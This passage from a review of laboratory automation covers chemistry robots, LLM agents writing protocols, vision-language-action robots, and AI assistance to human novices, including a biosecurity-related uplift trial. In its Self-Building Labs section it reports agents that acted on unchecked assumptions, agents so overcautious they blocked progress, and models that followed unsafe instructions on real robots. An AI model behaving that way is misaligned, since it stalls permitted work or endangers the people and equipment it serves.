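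The 2019 machine made three medicines, including the antihistamine diphenhydramine, with no human intervention during the syntheses. Yields and purities were comparable to or better than those of manual work. The 2020 system made 12 compounds from the literature, including the anaesthetic lidocaine. These were multi-step preparations with workups, which are rarely done on plates. But the chemists chose procedures that suited the modules, and people still had to assemble the glassware and fill the bottles. The Chemputer is reliable because it uses a fixed set of operations, so it cannot run a procedure that needs any other operation until somebody builds a module for it.

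### Language models start writing the code

All three designs need instructions in a form that most chemists have not learned to write. In 2023, it became clear that a general-purpose language model could write them. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent built on GPT-4 that could search the web, run calculations, consult equipment manuals and send code to a machine.

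In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, using an Opentrons OT-2 liquid handler and a plate of ready-made solutions. The agent read about the reactions online, chose suitable reactants from the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program failed at first because it used the wrong name for a heater-shaker command. The heater-shaker module came out after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist found the correct name in the manual, fixed the program and ran it successfully.

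Both reactions gave the expected product, according to gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, although the team checked only that the products had formed in the mixtures and did not isolate them. People supplied the solutions and moved the plates by hand. Boiko and colleagues state that people made no decisions during the work. This is impressive for 2023, but people had already made many of the decisions when they prepared the plate. In an easier test with coloured liquids, the agent needed a hint to consider how colours absorb light.

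Coscientist is also known for optimising reactions, but this part of the work involved no new experiments. The agent proposed conditions and received the yield from a table of earlier results. Boiko and colleagues scored each guess by its normalised advantage:

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) ÷ (best yield − average yield)

If the average yield in the table is 40% and the best is 95%, a guess that gives 73% scores 0.6. A random guess scores zero on average. Coscientist had up to 20 guesses per game, enough to try 5.2% of the combinations in one table and 6.9% in the other. Its scores rose as it received more results, and on the Suzuki table it did better than a standard optimisation program. However, it is unclear whether GPT-4 had seen the tables during training. Every experiment in the tables also already had a measured yield, so the agent never had to deal with a blocked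 pipette tip or an empty bottle.

*Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI in catalysis, describes most studies of language models in that field as proofs of concept that rely on constrained tasks, selected tools and substantial human oversight.

### How accurate the instructions are

Two successful reactions show that an agent can write working instructions, but not how often it does. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a large commercial liquid handler called Big Kahuna. The study ran each of 20 agent designs ten times on each of five benchmark experiments, for a total of 1,000 procedures. The experiments ranged from preparing eight calibration samples to a timed study with two plates. The designs differed in whether they used one agent or several, whether the models were trained to reason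 step by step, and whether the system had calculation tools and checked its own work.

An expert had written a reference procedure for each experiment, with between 6 and 21 steps. One measure, the F1 score, combines the share of the agent's steps that match the reference with the share of reference steps that the agent included:

F1 = 2 × matching steps ÷ (agent's steps + reference steps)

If the reference has 21 steps and the agent writes 22, of which 18 match, the score is 36 ÷ 43, or 0.84. The best design averaged about 0.87 over the five experiments. A second measure compares the amount of each chemical in each vial. The best design had a typical error of about 3% of the range between the smallest and largest amounts, which is 30 µL in an experiment where amounts run from 0 to 1,000 µL. An error of that size hardly matters for the solvent, but it is serious for a catalyst if a vial needs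 only 50 µL of it.

Reasoning made the largest difference. One task called for 0.6% of an additive in a final volume of 500 µL, with the additive supplied as a 1% solution. The vial needed 3 µL of pure additive, which meant adding 300 µL of the solution. Models without reasoning treated the solution as if it were pure. A robot following their instructions would add only 3 µL of solution, a hundredth of the right amount, and its log would show no error. Using reasoning models throughout a multi-agent system cut the average error in amounts by 83%.

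The F1 score counts every step equally, so it does not reflect how serious an error is. The reasoning designs lost points for splitting the addition of water into several steps, which wastes time but does no harm. An agent that forgets to stir loses about as many points, although the omission could ruin a reaction. Agents omitted stirring and other processing steps, partly because their instructions did not include the shaker speeds and temperatures the machine allowed.

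In AutoLabs, people answered the agent's questions, chose options such as pipette tip size, and checked the procedure before the machine could run it. A conventional program rather than a language model wrote the final machine file, because fixed rules did this without errors. The scores also leave out loading the machine with chemicals.

Human review does not catch all of the agent's mistakes. In the 2025 preprint by Panapitiya and colleagues, an expert in the machine worked with the agent and tried to correct every mistake. The results improved in most of the experiments, but the expert overlooked missing stir commands in one and caps assigned to the wrong plates in another. In a third, the expert caught an inserted delay that made the reaction timers useless, but missed a command that set the stirring speed to zero. Three software engineers and data scientists also tried the system, answering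 its questions without correcting it. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their procedures were less accurate than those the agent wrote when told to use its best judgement.

AutoLabs used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer models do better on comparable tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues connected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to EOS, a program that schedules and controls laboratory equipment. In a simulated laboratory for mixing colours, the agent wrote a correct protocol at the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%). One failure was a missing line of code, and in the other the agent planned to mix colours without fetching a beaker. Specifying a crystallisation campaign would take about 3,800 clicks and keystrokes in the visual editor, compared with 140 using the agent.

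EOS checks each protocol automatically and sends any errors back to the agent. This works well for errors such as a temperature too high for the heater, but it cannot catch a valid plan that is unsuitable. The agent's first attempt at the crystallisation campaign optimised only yield, although the original laboratory had also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. In another task, the agent assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. A person must approve every action that changes something in the laboratory, but they could object to this mistake only if they knew the balance needed zeroing.

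A second language model can act as an extra check. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) pairs one model that writes the robot's commands with another that looks for omitted steps, inconsistent values and commands the equipment cannot carry out. This should catch many errors, but if both models work from the same incorrect description of the laboratory, the second may approve a protocol that fails.

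Success rates seem to be lower when agents have a wider choice of equipment. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a study in which agents could use the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged only 24.9% of 607 protocols executable. The laboratories, tasks and grading differed from those behind the 97% from EOS, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that a high score on a few well-defined tasks may not carry over to a whole laboratory.

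Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, gave 14 language models 1,078 chemistry tasks that required software tools. The best model scored 0.545 overall, and the hardest areas were synthesis planning and choosing successive experiments. The laboratory tasks used simulators or existing data, so the score does not directly measure how often a real experiment would work.

### From instructions to material

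*AgentChemist*, the system that titrated for almost eight hours without help, tests agents on real material. It uses a two-armed mobile robot that handles ordinary beakers, a balance and a rubber-bulbed dropper. During a titration, the robot slowly squeezes the bulb while cameras monitor the instruments and microphones in the grippers detect falling drops. Three repeat runs gave values for the two acidity constants of maleic acid within 3% of the published ones.

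In its other main task, the robot weighed table salt and added it to a beaker of water for stirring. It succeeded in 98% of trials with the equipment in its usual places and in 94% when beakers of several sizes were present. The average weighing errors were 0.08 g and 0.11 g, respectively. For a 2.5 g portion of salt, an error of 0.08 g is about 3%, which is accurate enough for many solutions. But medicinal chemists often weigh out 50 mg of a compound, which is less than the error itself. The definition of success was also generous, since in a separate series of ten trials, all ten counted as successes even though two missed the target accuracy of 0.12 g.

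People arranged the instruments in preset positions, calibrated the gripper and recorded hundreds of demonstrations by remote control. The robot reported any problem it could not correct and waited for new instructions. When the developers replaced the language models that plan and supervise the work with older, simpler software, the share of completed tasks fell from 96% to 78%. Even without the language models, the hardware, calibration and trained movements were enough to complete most of the tasks.

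Neither task makes a new substance, but the company Onepot AI uses its platform to make new compounds, which it sells. Boiko, who led the work on Coscientist, co-wrote *onepot CORE* (Tyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company makes small molecules for drug research. A customer picks a compound from a catalogue of 3.4 billion, nearly all of which have never been ordered. Software selects a route and orders any missing starting materials. Once these arrive, a liquid handler combines solutions of the starting materials, inside a glovebox if necessary. The mixture is heated if the reaction needs it, and then goes through a basic workup. A chromatography machine purifies the product by collecting the liquid that contains the expected mass. Finally, LC-MS checks the purity, and an evaporator removes the solvent.

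The company's AI agent, Phil, developed the protocols for these reactions. It designed experiments, ran them on the equipment, analysed the results and used them to revise the protocol and choose the next experiment, which is much more than translating a chemist's instructions.

The platform's catalogue is large even though it uses only seven reactions, most of which join two building blocks. With 10,000 building blocks of each of two kinds, a single reaction gives 100 million possible products. Like the plate, the tube and the Chemputer, the platform gains reliability by leaving out difficult chemistry. Tyrin and colleagues removed highly reactive building blocks and used a model trained on earlier results to filter out combinations that would probably fail. The Buchwald-Hartwig reaction, one of the seven, could in principle give more products than the most common reaction in the catalogue,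 but it is more sensitive, so the filter removed most of its combinations.

Even so, many attempts fail. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (Seal, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), which two members of the company co-wrote, reports average success rates of 50% to 88%, depending on the reaction, and an output of tens of compounds a day. These are good rates for compounds that mostly have no published synthesis. The company plans to add multi-step chemistry, but longer routes would succeed less often. If each step succeeded independently at the reported rates, a three-step route would succeed 13% to 68% of the time.

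The team made 24 varied compounds and checked their identity by NMR, and all the spectra fitted the intended structures. For one compound, LC-MS had shown a single peak, implying 100% purity, but NMR revealed leftover starting material and put the purity at about 95%. These compounds were a validation set, not a random sample of orders, and everyone who wrote the *onepot CORE* paper works for the company.

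Tyrin and colleagues describe how incoming chemicals are unpacked, registered, transferred to standard vials and dissolved, but do not specify whether people or machines do each job. Seal and colleagues list the equipment as a tube picker, a machine that removes caps, a liquid handler, a plate sealer and an LC-MS system. None of these can open a parcel or carry a plate across a room, so people probably still do both. In the company's first order, for 50 compounds, the synthesis took one or two days, and most of the remaining time was spent waiting for suppliers.

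### What better code cannot add

Agents have become good at turning a request into instructions for a machine. In 2019, chemists had to write the recipe files for Coley's flow platform. A current agent can write a comparable file in minutes, correct its own mistakes and, in Phil's case, improve the recipe from the results. This removes a real obstacle, since few people know both how to program a robot and how to run a reaction.

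Translation does not change which operations the machine can perform. Angelopoulos and colleagues described a liquid-extraction laboratory to their agent as 8 devices and 17 tasks. The agent can combine these tasks in a huge number of ways, and a better agent will find better combinations, but none will produce an NMR spectrum because none of the devices is an NMR spectrometer. Similarly, the Chemputer's compiler cannot compile a procedure that requires filtration when its map lacks a filter.

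The main objection is that better code often does seem to extend a machine's abilities. Tuning its speeds lets an ordinary pipette handle liquids more than ten times as thick as it is rated for. Google's agent found a way to mix liquid in a trough too short to fit all eight pipette tips. In *LabApprentice*, an agent revises its own code on a real bench and operates unmodified laboratory instruments. A general-purpose arm can move in many ways, but most are useless until somebody writes the right program, so better code can achieve far more with an arm than with a plate sealer.

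In each of these cases, though, the hardware could already make the necessary movement, and the code provided a way to use it. An agent can therefore add only as much as the machine's unused physical range allows. Code cannot make a plastic plate resist a solvent that dissolves it, or let a balance detect a mass below its resolution. For the same reason, a chemist had to handle VibeSyn's corrosive reagent.

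Onepot plans to add both reactions that its current equipment can run and reactions that need new hardware. Phil can develop a protocol for another reaction on the existing liquid handler, with new starting materials and perhaps a few weeks of experiments. The company also wants to offer reactions driven by light or electricity, but someone first has to install lamps and electrodes.

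## Mobile and general-purpose laboratory robots

Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool runs light-driven reactions in its automated laboratory without fitting lamps to its synthesis machine. A mobile robot carries sealed vials from the machine across the room to a commercial photoreactor and brings them back after irradiation.

Mobile and general-purpose robots are the main alternative to purpose-built machines. The laboratory keeps instruments designed for people and adds a robot that moves between them, as a chemist would. A robot with good enough hands and sensors could in principle use anything a chemist uses. Robots can now reliably carry racks and plates, but they can't yet reliably handle ordinary glassware.

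### Carrying samples between instruments

The Liverpool group's first mobile robot worked on photocatalysts, materials that use light to release hydrogen from water. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) reports that the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, while a statistical search program used earlier results to choose each batch. The search covered ten variables and found mixtures six times as active as the initial ones.

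According to the review *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis through high-throughput tools*, the robot used in those eight days took two years to develop and linked eight separate stations, including ones for dispensing solids and liquids. The workflow was limited to one kind of chemistry. It could not handle organic solvents, and its only measurement was gas chromatography, which gave one number per sample.

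In the group's 2024 system, described in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, robots carried samples from a commercial synthesiser to an LC-MS instrument and a small NMR spectrometer. Chemists could still use both instruments between deliveries. In a run of almost four days, the system attempted six compounds, judged five of them successful, repeated those five on a larger scale and used them in two further types of reaction. People chose the reactions, the building blocks and the rules for passing each test before the run. During it, they only restocked chemicals and consumables. Afterwards, they purified the successful final products on a separate machine.

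The instruments needed few changes. The team put motors on the synthesiser's door, installed light curtains to protect people, and designed gripper fingertips and sample racks for 3D printing. The LC-MS instrument had an attachment that let a robot load it. More importantly, the synthesiser itself drew a little liquid from each reaction and prepared it for the two instruments, so the robots only had to move containers. The robots made no placement errors in the experiments, but the workflow took more than a year to develop and debug before it was stable enough to run them.

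### How images and instructions become movements

The Liverpool robots followed movements that people had programmed for particular stations. A robot that could respond to "put the beaker on the balance" would need much less programming. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They generally work in a repeating cycle:

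1. Cameras on the robot's wrist and around the bench take pictures, and the robot's sensors report its joint angles.
2. A vision-language model turns the images and the instruction into a long list of numbers.
3. A second network, called the action expert, uses these numbers and the joint angles to produce a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot carries out the movements, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

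For the third step, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabVLA*, use a method called flow matching. The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a usable movement in ten small steps:

new value = old value + predicted direction ÷ 10

Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.8 on the model's scale and the random starting value is −0.2. During training, the network receives points on the line between the two and learns to predict the difference, 1.0. After training, ten steps of 0.1 would ideally move the value from −0.2 to 0.8. The model does this calculation for every joint and every moment of the movement at once.

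Most examples of the right movements come from people. In *LabDex* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an operator controlled a robot arm with a position tracker and its multi-fingered hand with a sensor glove. The arm has 7 joints and the hand 12, so each action consists of 19 numbers. The main model tested predicts 50 actions at a time, or 2.5 seconds of movement at 20 recordings per second. Zhu and colleagues consider this kind of remote control a good source of training data because it captures adjustments that conventional automation never records. It also lets chemists stay away from hazardous materials while giving demonstrations.

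Training data is easier to produce in simulation. Ren and colleagues built software that generated 10,000 virtual laboratory scenes, combined basic skills into tasks, and kept only the attempts that succeeded. The simulated liquid is a coloured shape inside a vessel, and the software moves it to the second vessel when a pour counts as successful. A model can learn the arm movement for pouring from these scenes, but not how a real liquid dribbles down the outside of a beaker.

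### Why glass, liquids and tight fits are hard

Most light passes through clear glass or bends, so a depth camera pointed at a beaker may measure the distance to the bench behind it. *RoboChemist* (2025) reports that systems that rely on depth cameras and on outlining each object struggle with transparent containers. Its system uses a vision-language model to plan the task, add visual prompts to the camera image for the action model, and check the results. The system's average success rate was 23.57% higher than that of earlier methods, but a relative gain does not show whether a robot is reliable enough to run unattended.

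Pouring requires a precise tilt, and the right angle changes as the vessel empties. The model in the LabVLA study received no measurement of the liquid level. In simulation, with 120 attempts per task and setting, it succeeded at pouring 43% of the time in familiar scenes and 34% in altered ones, compared with at least 98% in both for pressing buttons. Part of the difficulty is a lack of relevant training, however. When Ren and colleagues trained a smaller model on their simulated laboratory data, its pouring success rate in altered scenes rose from 25% to 65%.

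Touching hard objects is difficult for robots because a small position error can produce a large force. If the force between a gripper and a drawer rises by 20 newtons for each millimetre of movement, pushing one millimetre too far applies about the weight of a 2 kg mass. A camera may not detect an error that small. Tang and colleagues' robot switched on a heater in only 12% of trials, and they suggest that its lack of touch sensing may be the reason. Although the robots and models differed, the contrast with the nearly perfect button-pressing in simulation is a good reason to test on real equipment.

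Touch sensors need calibration too. Xu and colleagues consider contact-dependent tasks an unsolved problem and call for measuring touch in newtons and checking the measurements against a reference sensor as the robot's own sensor wears. Researchers would then have a record of how hard a robot pressed on a lid, instead of having to infer it from a report that the task succeeded.

### Success rates on real robots

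Ren and colleagues tested their model on a real robot arm, which had to shake a liquid, pour a liquid, operate a magnetic stirrer, and insert and remove a funnel. Each of these four tasks combined two to four basic skills. The team recorded 50 demonstrations per task, all with the target inside a 5 × 5 cm area, and then ran 50 trials of each task in each setting. The settings differed in layout but not in the type of glassware. The average success rate was 86.5% with targets in the familiar area and a clear bench, 80.0% with targets in new positions, and 74.0% when the bench was also cluttered.

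These results are encouraging for so few demonstrations. A competing model, DreamZero, scored 75.5% in the hardest setting. With 50 trials per task, differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, and Ren and colleagues attribute most such differences on individual tasks to chance.

Tang and colleagues tested three models on a more varied set of 26 single skills, with 200 demonstrations and 50 trials per skill. The best model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, succeeded in 57% of trials on average when the objects were familiar and their positions were within the trained range. Its success rate was 92% for placing objects it already held, but only 46% for picking objects up and 30% for inserting them. It picked up a 200 ml beaker in every trial but a graduated cylinder in only 4%. A model without the same broad pretraining averaged 34%, and another only 2%.

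Further tests with π<sub>0.5</sub> show how much the results depended on familiar conditions:

| Task | What was new | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a 200 ml beaker | Nothing | 100% |
| Same task, graduated cylinder nearby | Layout | 42% |
| Same task, graduated cylinder and conical flask nearby | Layout | 16% |
| Same task, 100 ml beaker nearby | Layout | 0% |
| Pick up a 100 ml beaker | Object | 96% |
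| Pick up a reagent bottle | Object | 20% |
| Pick up a three-neck flask | Object | 0% |

For the new objects, the team used a version of the model trained on six grasping tasks together. This version worked well with a smaller beaker but not with an object of a different shape. The failure with two beakers side by side is more worrying for a chemist, because most benches hold several similar containers.

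No model completed the longest task, which was to place a funnel on a round-bottom flask, pour in table salt and put everything back. With π<sub>0.5</sub>, the robot picked up the funnel in 27 of 50 trials but placed it on the flask in only one. In that trial, it completed five of the seven steps and then failed to remove the funnel.

The same model completed the four-skill funnel task in 78% of trials in the easiest setting of the LabVLA study, but in the LabDex study it placed a funnel on a flask in only 20% of trials, even when that was the only step. The equipment and tasks differed, so neither figure measures how well robots handle funnels in general. Both are far below the reliability of programmed robots on narrow jobs such as moving containers, which the 2024 Liverpool robots did without a placement error.

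### Self-Building Labs

A language model can also write programs for a robot instead of directly producing its movements. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system from the University of Toronto and its partners in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes the robot's programs. A researcher states a scientific goal, and AI agents work out which abilities the laboratory lacks and try to develop them.

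The agents first build a digital model of the room from photographs, equipment model numbers and the instruments' software interfaces. For each instrument, they look for an existing 3D design or build an approximate one from manuals and pictures, then add moving parts such as doors. They correct the instruments' positions in the model by comparing simulated views with pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist. The simulated instruments accept the same commands as the real ones, so the same program can run on either.

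The agents then try out sequences of actions in simulation while a motion planner looks for paths that avoid collisions. Long movements often work on the real robot without changes. Grasping and insertion are more sensitive to small errors in the digital model, so the agents refine them by trial and error on the real equipment, with the user's approval.

To insert a plate into a holder, the robot uses the camera to line up the plate, then lowers it while measuring force and torque at the wrist. If the plate touches something too early, the robot stops lowering it and makes small sideways movements until the force drops. It then continues lowering the plate, checks the height and force before opening the gripper, and inspects the plate with the camera afterwards.

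Force sensing also limits damage. In a simulated test, the arm pressed against an obstruction at 1 mm per second, and the force rose by 20 newtons per millimetre:

- The force reached the 3-newton limit after 0.15 seconds.
- Stopping took another 0.2 seconds, so the arm moved 0.35 mm in total.
- 0.35 mm × 20 newtons per mm = 7 newtons

Without the limit, the force after one second was 20 newtons. Bai and colleagues keep such limits outside the language model, citing tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions.

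The agents' cycle of reasoning, writing code and checking the result was too slow for a chemical workflow, so once a procedure worked repeatedly, they saved it as an ordinary program with sensor checks and responses to expected faults. The language model takes over again only in conditions the program doesn't cover.

### The quantum-dot experiment

The main demonstration was a synthesis of cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. The agents designed 48 mixtures that varied in acidity and proportions of ingredients, and assigned each to two wells of a 96-well plate. A liquid handler carried out 236 commands to prepare them.

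A robotic arm on a rail then moved the plate in 19 stages. It took the plate to a sealing machine and then to an intermediate holder, where it regripped the plate by its short side so it could load it into an optical reader. The reader warmed the samples and measured them for eight hours. Light emission from the brightest well increased in a way consistent with quantum dot growth.

The agents did a great deal of programming and planning, but people still supplied the photographs, made the stock solutions and pipetted them by hand into a source plate. People also told the system what the plate contained and which pipette tips were available, and they approved the experimental plan. The laboratory already had the arm, the rail and a software interface for each instrument, and custom 3D-printed holders held the plate in a fixed position at several stations.

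During development, people also resolved problems that the agents could not. Some agents acted on assumptions they should have checked, some were so cautious that they blocked progress, and others repeated the same disagreement until a person intervened. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agents could not tell failure from success.

On their project page, Bai and colleagues present the quantum-dot work as one complete experiment. A single run of 19 stages shows that the system can complete the experiment, but gives little information about how often it would. Even a robot that failed 3% of the time at each stage would complete all 19 in 56% of runs.

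Other tests in the study reveal more about handling equipment made for people. The robot loaded a plate into a liquid chromatography instrument whose drawer was designed for manual use, with as little as 0.19 mm of clearance on each side. The researchers had fixed magnets to the drawer for the gripper to pull, but the magnets separated before the drawer was fully open. The agents then worked out how to hook a gripper finger behind the front panel.

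In another test, an agent designed a missing vial holder, made it on a 3D printer and used a robot to install it. The agent relied on a printer and robot arm that the laboratory already had, but a laboratory with a printer can make many simple parts it lacks, so its hardware limits are much less fixed. The larger demonstrations, in which several robots prepare buffer solutions or carry samples between floors by lift, were only simulated.

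### The cost of adding an operation

Cooper told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a hardwired system is expensive and can take a year. *Navigating the landscape of modular reconfigurable laboratory automation in chemistry* (Moreno, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes current automation as too costly and complicated for laboratories that often repurpose their equipment. It reviews modular hardware as a solution, in which each module performs one operation and people or machines can quickly swap the modules and connections. Zhu and colleagues compare the idea to a Lego set, but point out that research groups typically write their own control software, so modules from different groups do not work together.

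Mobile robots were no quicker to set up the first time. One Liverpool system took two years and the other took more than one. They should save time when a lab adds another instrument, because a robot that can already carry vials needs only a new destination and a way to load the samples. The photoreactor is an example, although the team also had to connect a small computer to switch its lights on and off.

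Teaching a new hand movement can be much faster still. If recording one demonstration and resetting the bench takes two minutes, 200 demonstrations take less than seven hours. In Tang and colleagues' tests, success at picking up a beaker rose from 30% with 50 demonstrations to 100% with 200. However, 200 demonstrations gave only 4% success with a graduated cylinder, so the time needed to teach a reliable skill is hard to predict.

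A robot skill that is quick to teach can be worth having even if it often fails. Suppose a dedicated module takes 300 hours to build and never fails, while a robot skill takes 10 hours to teach and fails 14% of the time. If a person can fix each failure in 10 minutes, the repairs average 1.4 minutes of human time per use, and they would use up the 290 hours saved only after more than 12,000 uses. If each failure instead ruins a sample that took eight hours to make, the average loss rises to 67 minutes per use, and the module saves time overall after about 260 uses. General-purpose robots are therefore best suited to occasional operations on replaceable samples, and least suited to the end of a long synthesis.

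AI agents can also make fixed machines easier to work with. Bai and colleagues gave an agent access to an existing flow-chemistry platform but withheld its usual control programs. In about 90 minutes, the agent built a digital model of the platform and its 28 fluid channels. After calibration, the model predicted when liquid would reach downstream sensors to within 1.4 seconds, in 12 test passages lasting 5 to 10 minutes. A person still had to help determine how far a needle could safely descend, because the cameras could not show it. Easier programming may therefore favour modular machines as much as general robots.

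### What would show that general robots have caught up

Reliability tests would have to be much larger. If a robot succeeds in all 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.5% with the same confidence takes about 600 trials without a failure. The robot would need to meet this standard for filtering, separating layers and scraping out sticky solids as well as for lifting beakers. The glassware and bench layout should be new to the robot, and a laboratory that did not develop the system should run the tests.

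The tests should also end with a product, not just a completed movement. A convincing test would give a robot and a chemist the same unfamiliar procedure with real reagents, from weighing to purification, and compare the independently measured yield and purity of their products. *Self-Building Labs* used real reagents, but people prepared the stock solutions and nobody had to isolate the product.

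The most direct measure of the labor general robots require would be the total human hours needed to set up each new procedure, including making holders, recording demonstrations and rescuing failed trials. If these robots are catching up with modular machines, those hours should fall from one procedure to the next and end up below the time needed to reconfigure a modular machine for the same work. Bai and colleagues say their next step is to measure whether the hours fall. Moreno and colleagues call for standard benchmarks for comparing platforms, which would help test general robots against modular machines.

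## People carrying out an AI system's instructions

An AI system without a robot can give instructions to a person, who carries them out and reports what happened. People can handle unfamiliar glassware without being programmed. For example, robots still have trouble putting a funnel on a flask, but a person can do it after being told once. People also notice smells and rattles that nobody thought to install a sensor for.

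The weak point is communication between the system and the person. Suppose the system's instructions are to add a reagent over ten minutes, and the person adds it in three and types "done". The system receives only the report that the addition has finished, not how long it took. A person can report such a discrepancy, which a faulty pipette can't, but they may not know about it, and if they do, they will mention it only if they think it matters. Beginners often don't know what matters.

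Communication between the person and the AI system is also slow. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that beginners in a biology laboratory sent AI models an average of 23 prompts a day in four-hour sessions, or about one every ten minutes. Between prompts, the person has to rely on what they can do and notice without being told.

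### Tacit knowledge

Much of what experienced people do without being told is tacit knowledge. In the natural sciences, the term is most closely tied to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises his view that science depends on learned practices and unstated standards as well as on explicit methods. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish three kinds:

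- Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could put into words but usually hasn't. A chemist's notes may say "rinse with water" when she always uses ice-cold water, because warm water would dissolve some of the product. One more word in the notes would pass this on.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body learns by practice, such as how hard to tap a spatula to drop a few milligrams of powder. A student can read a perfect description of this and still overshoot.
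- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. One chemist knows the reaction, a technician knows how the instrument drifts, and nobody knows the whole procedure.

An AI model can help most directly with weak tacit knowledge, which is information the person lacks. It cannot give anyone the manual skill that comes from practice. It is harder to say whether a model can replace a group of specialists, because it may know something about every specialty but has never worked with the particular instrument being used.

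### Copying a laser

In the classic study of tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories in the early 1970s as they tried to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and descriptions of it were in print. Collins found that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Talking to somebody who had only read about one didn't help, and even good contacts didn't guarantee success.

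One hidden requirement was that a certain wire be short. A circuit diagram shows what a wire connects, not how long it should be. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser made the wire short without knowing that its length mattered.

Nobody could have written a warning about the wire until somebody identified the problem, but after that a single sentence could prevent it, so this turned out to be weak tacit knowledge. A current AI model might well suspect the wire from general knowledge of electronics, but only if the builder mentioned its length or sent a photograph.

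### Whether a model can put skill into words

The dispute about AI and tacit knowledge has mostly concerned biological weapons, but the arguments apply to laboratory work in general. In the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In their view, a technical project consists of separate elements that language models can describe in words. As evidence, they cite conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a biological procedure, and a historical case of a person without scientific training who learned demanding technical work from online sources.

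Breaking the problem down is useful because "tacit knowledge" can otherwise come to mean everything that makes laboratory work hard. But the evidence has gaps. The conversations tested only the text of the instructions, which nobody carried out. The historical case shows that one determined person could learn from written sources, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The definition of tacit knowledge is also open to question. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only while nobody can easily articulate it, so anything a model explains stops being tacit.

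Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programmes, takes the opposite view in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes four main objections:

- Beginners cannot tell when an AI model's advice is wrong.
- Even correct instructions need adapting to the local water, equipment and reagents, which takes experiments.
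- Experts do some essential things unconsciously, so a newcomer can learn them only by working alongside the expert for a long time.
- A large project also has to fit many stages together, and this depends on how well the organisation lets people learn from each other.

She cites a Soviet plant that received full protocols and samples from the institute that had developed a product. The plant's staff could not make the product until the institute's scientists came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years.

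This is strong evidence that even a well-funded organisation can fail when it has only documents to work from. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the staff had no adviser they could question at any hour. The objection about bad advice should also weaken as models make fewer mistakes. The objection about local conditions seems likely to last longer, because text can't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has done at that site. Revill and Jefferson take a position in between, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

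How much organisation a synthesis needs depends largely on the task. One person can make aspirin alone, whereas a thirty-step synthesis can occupy a research group for years.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested the question directly in the largest trial of its kind, run by the research organisation Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one after seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

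Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked the second group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could watch videos and read forums but could not ask anyone for help. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to an ordinary internet search.

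Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks with harmless materials: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no procedures, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

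The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it, and five in the internet group:

- AI group: 4 ÷ 77 = 5.2%
- internet group: 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%
- ratio: 5.2 ÷ 6.6 = 0.79

There were so few successes that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI making people much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed.

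Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. After seeing the low completion rates, they designed an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

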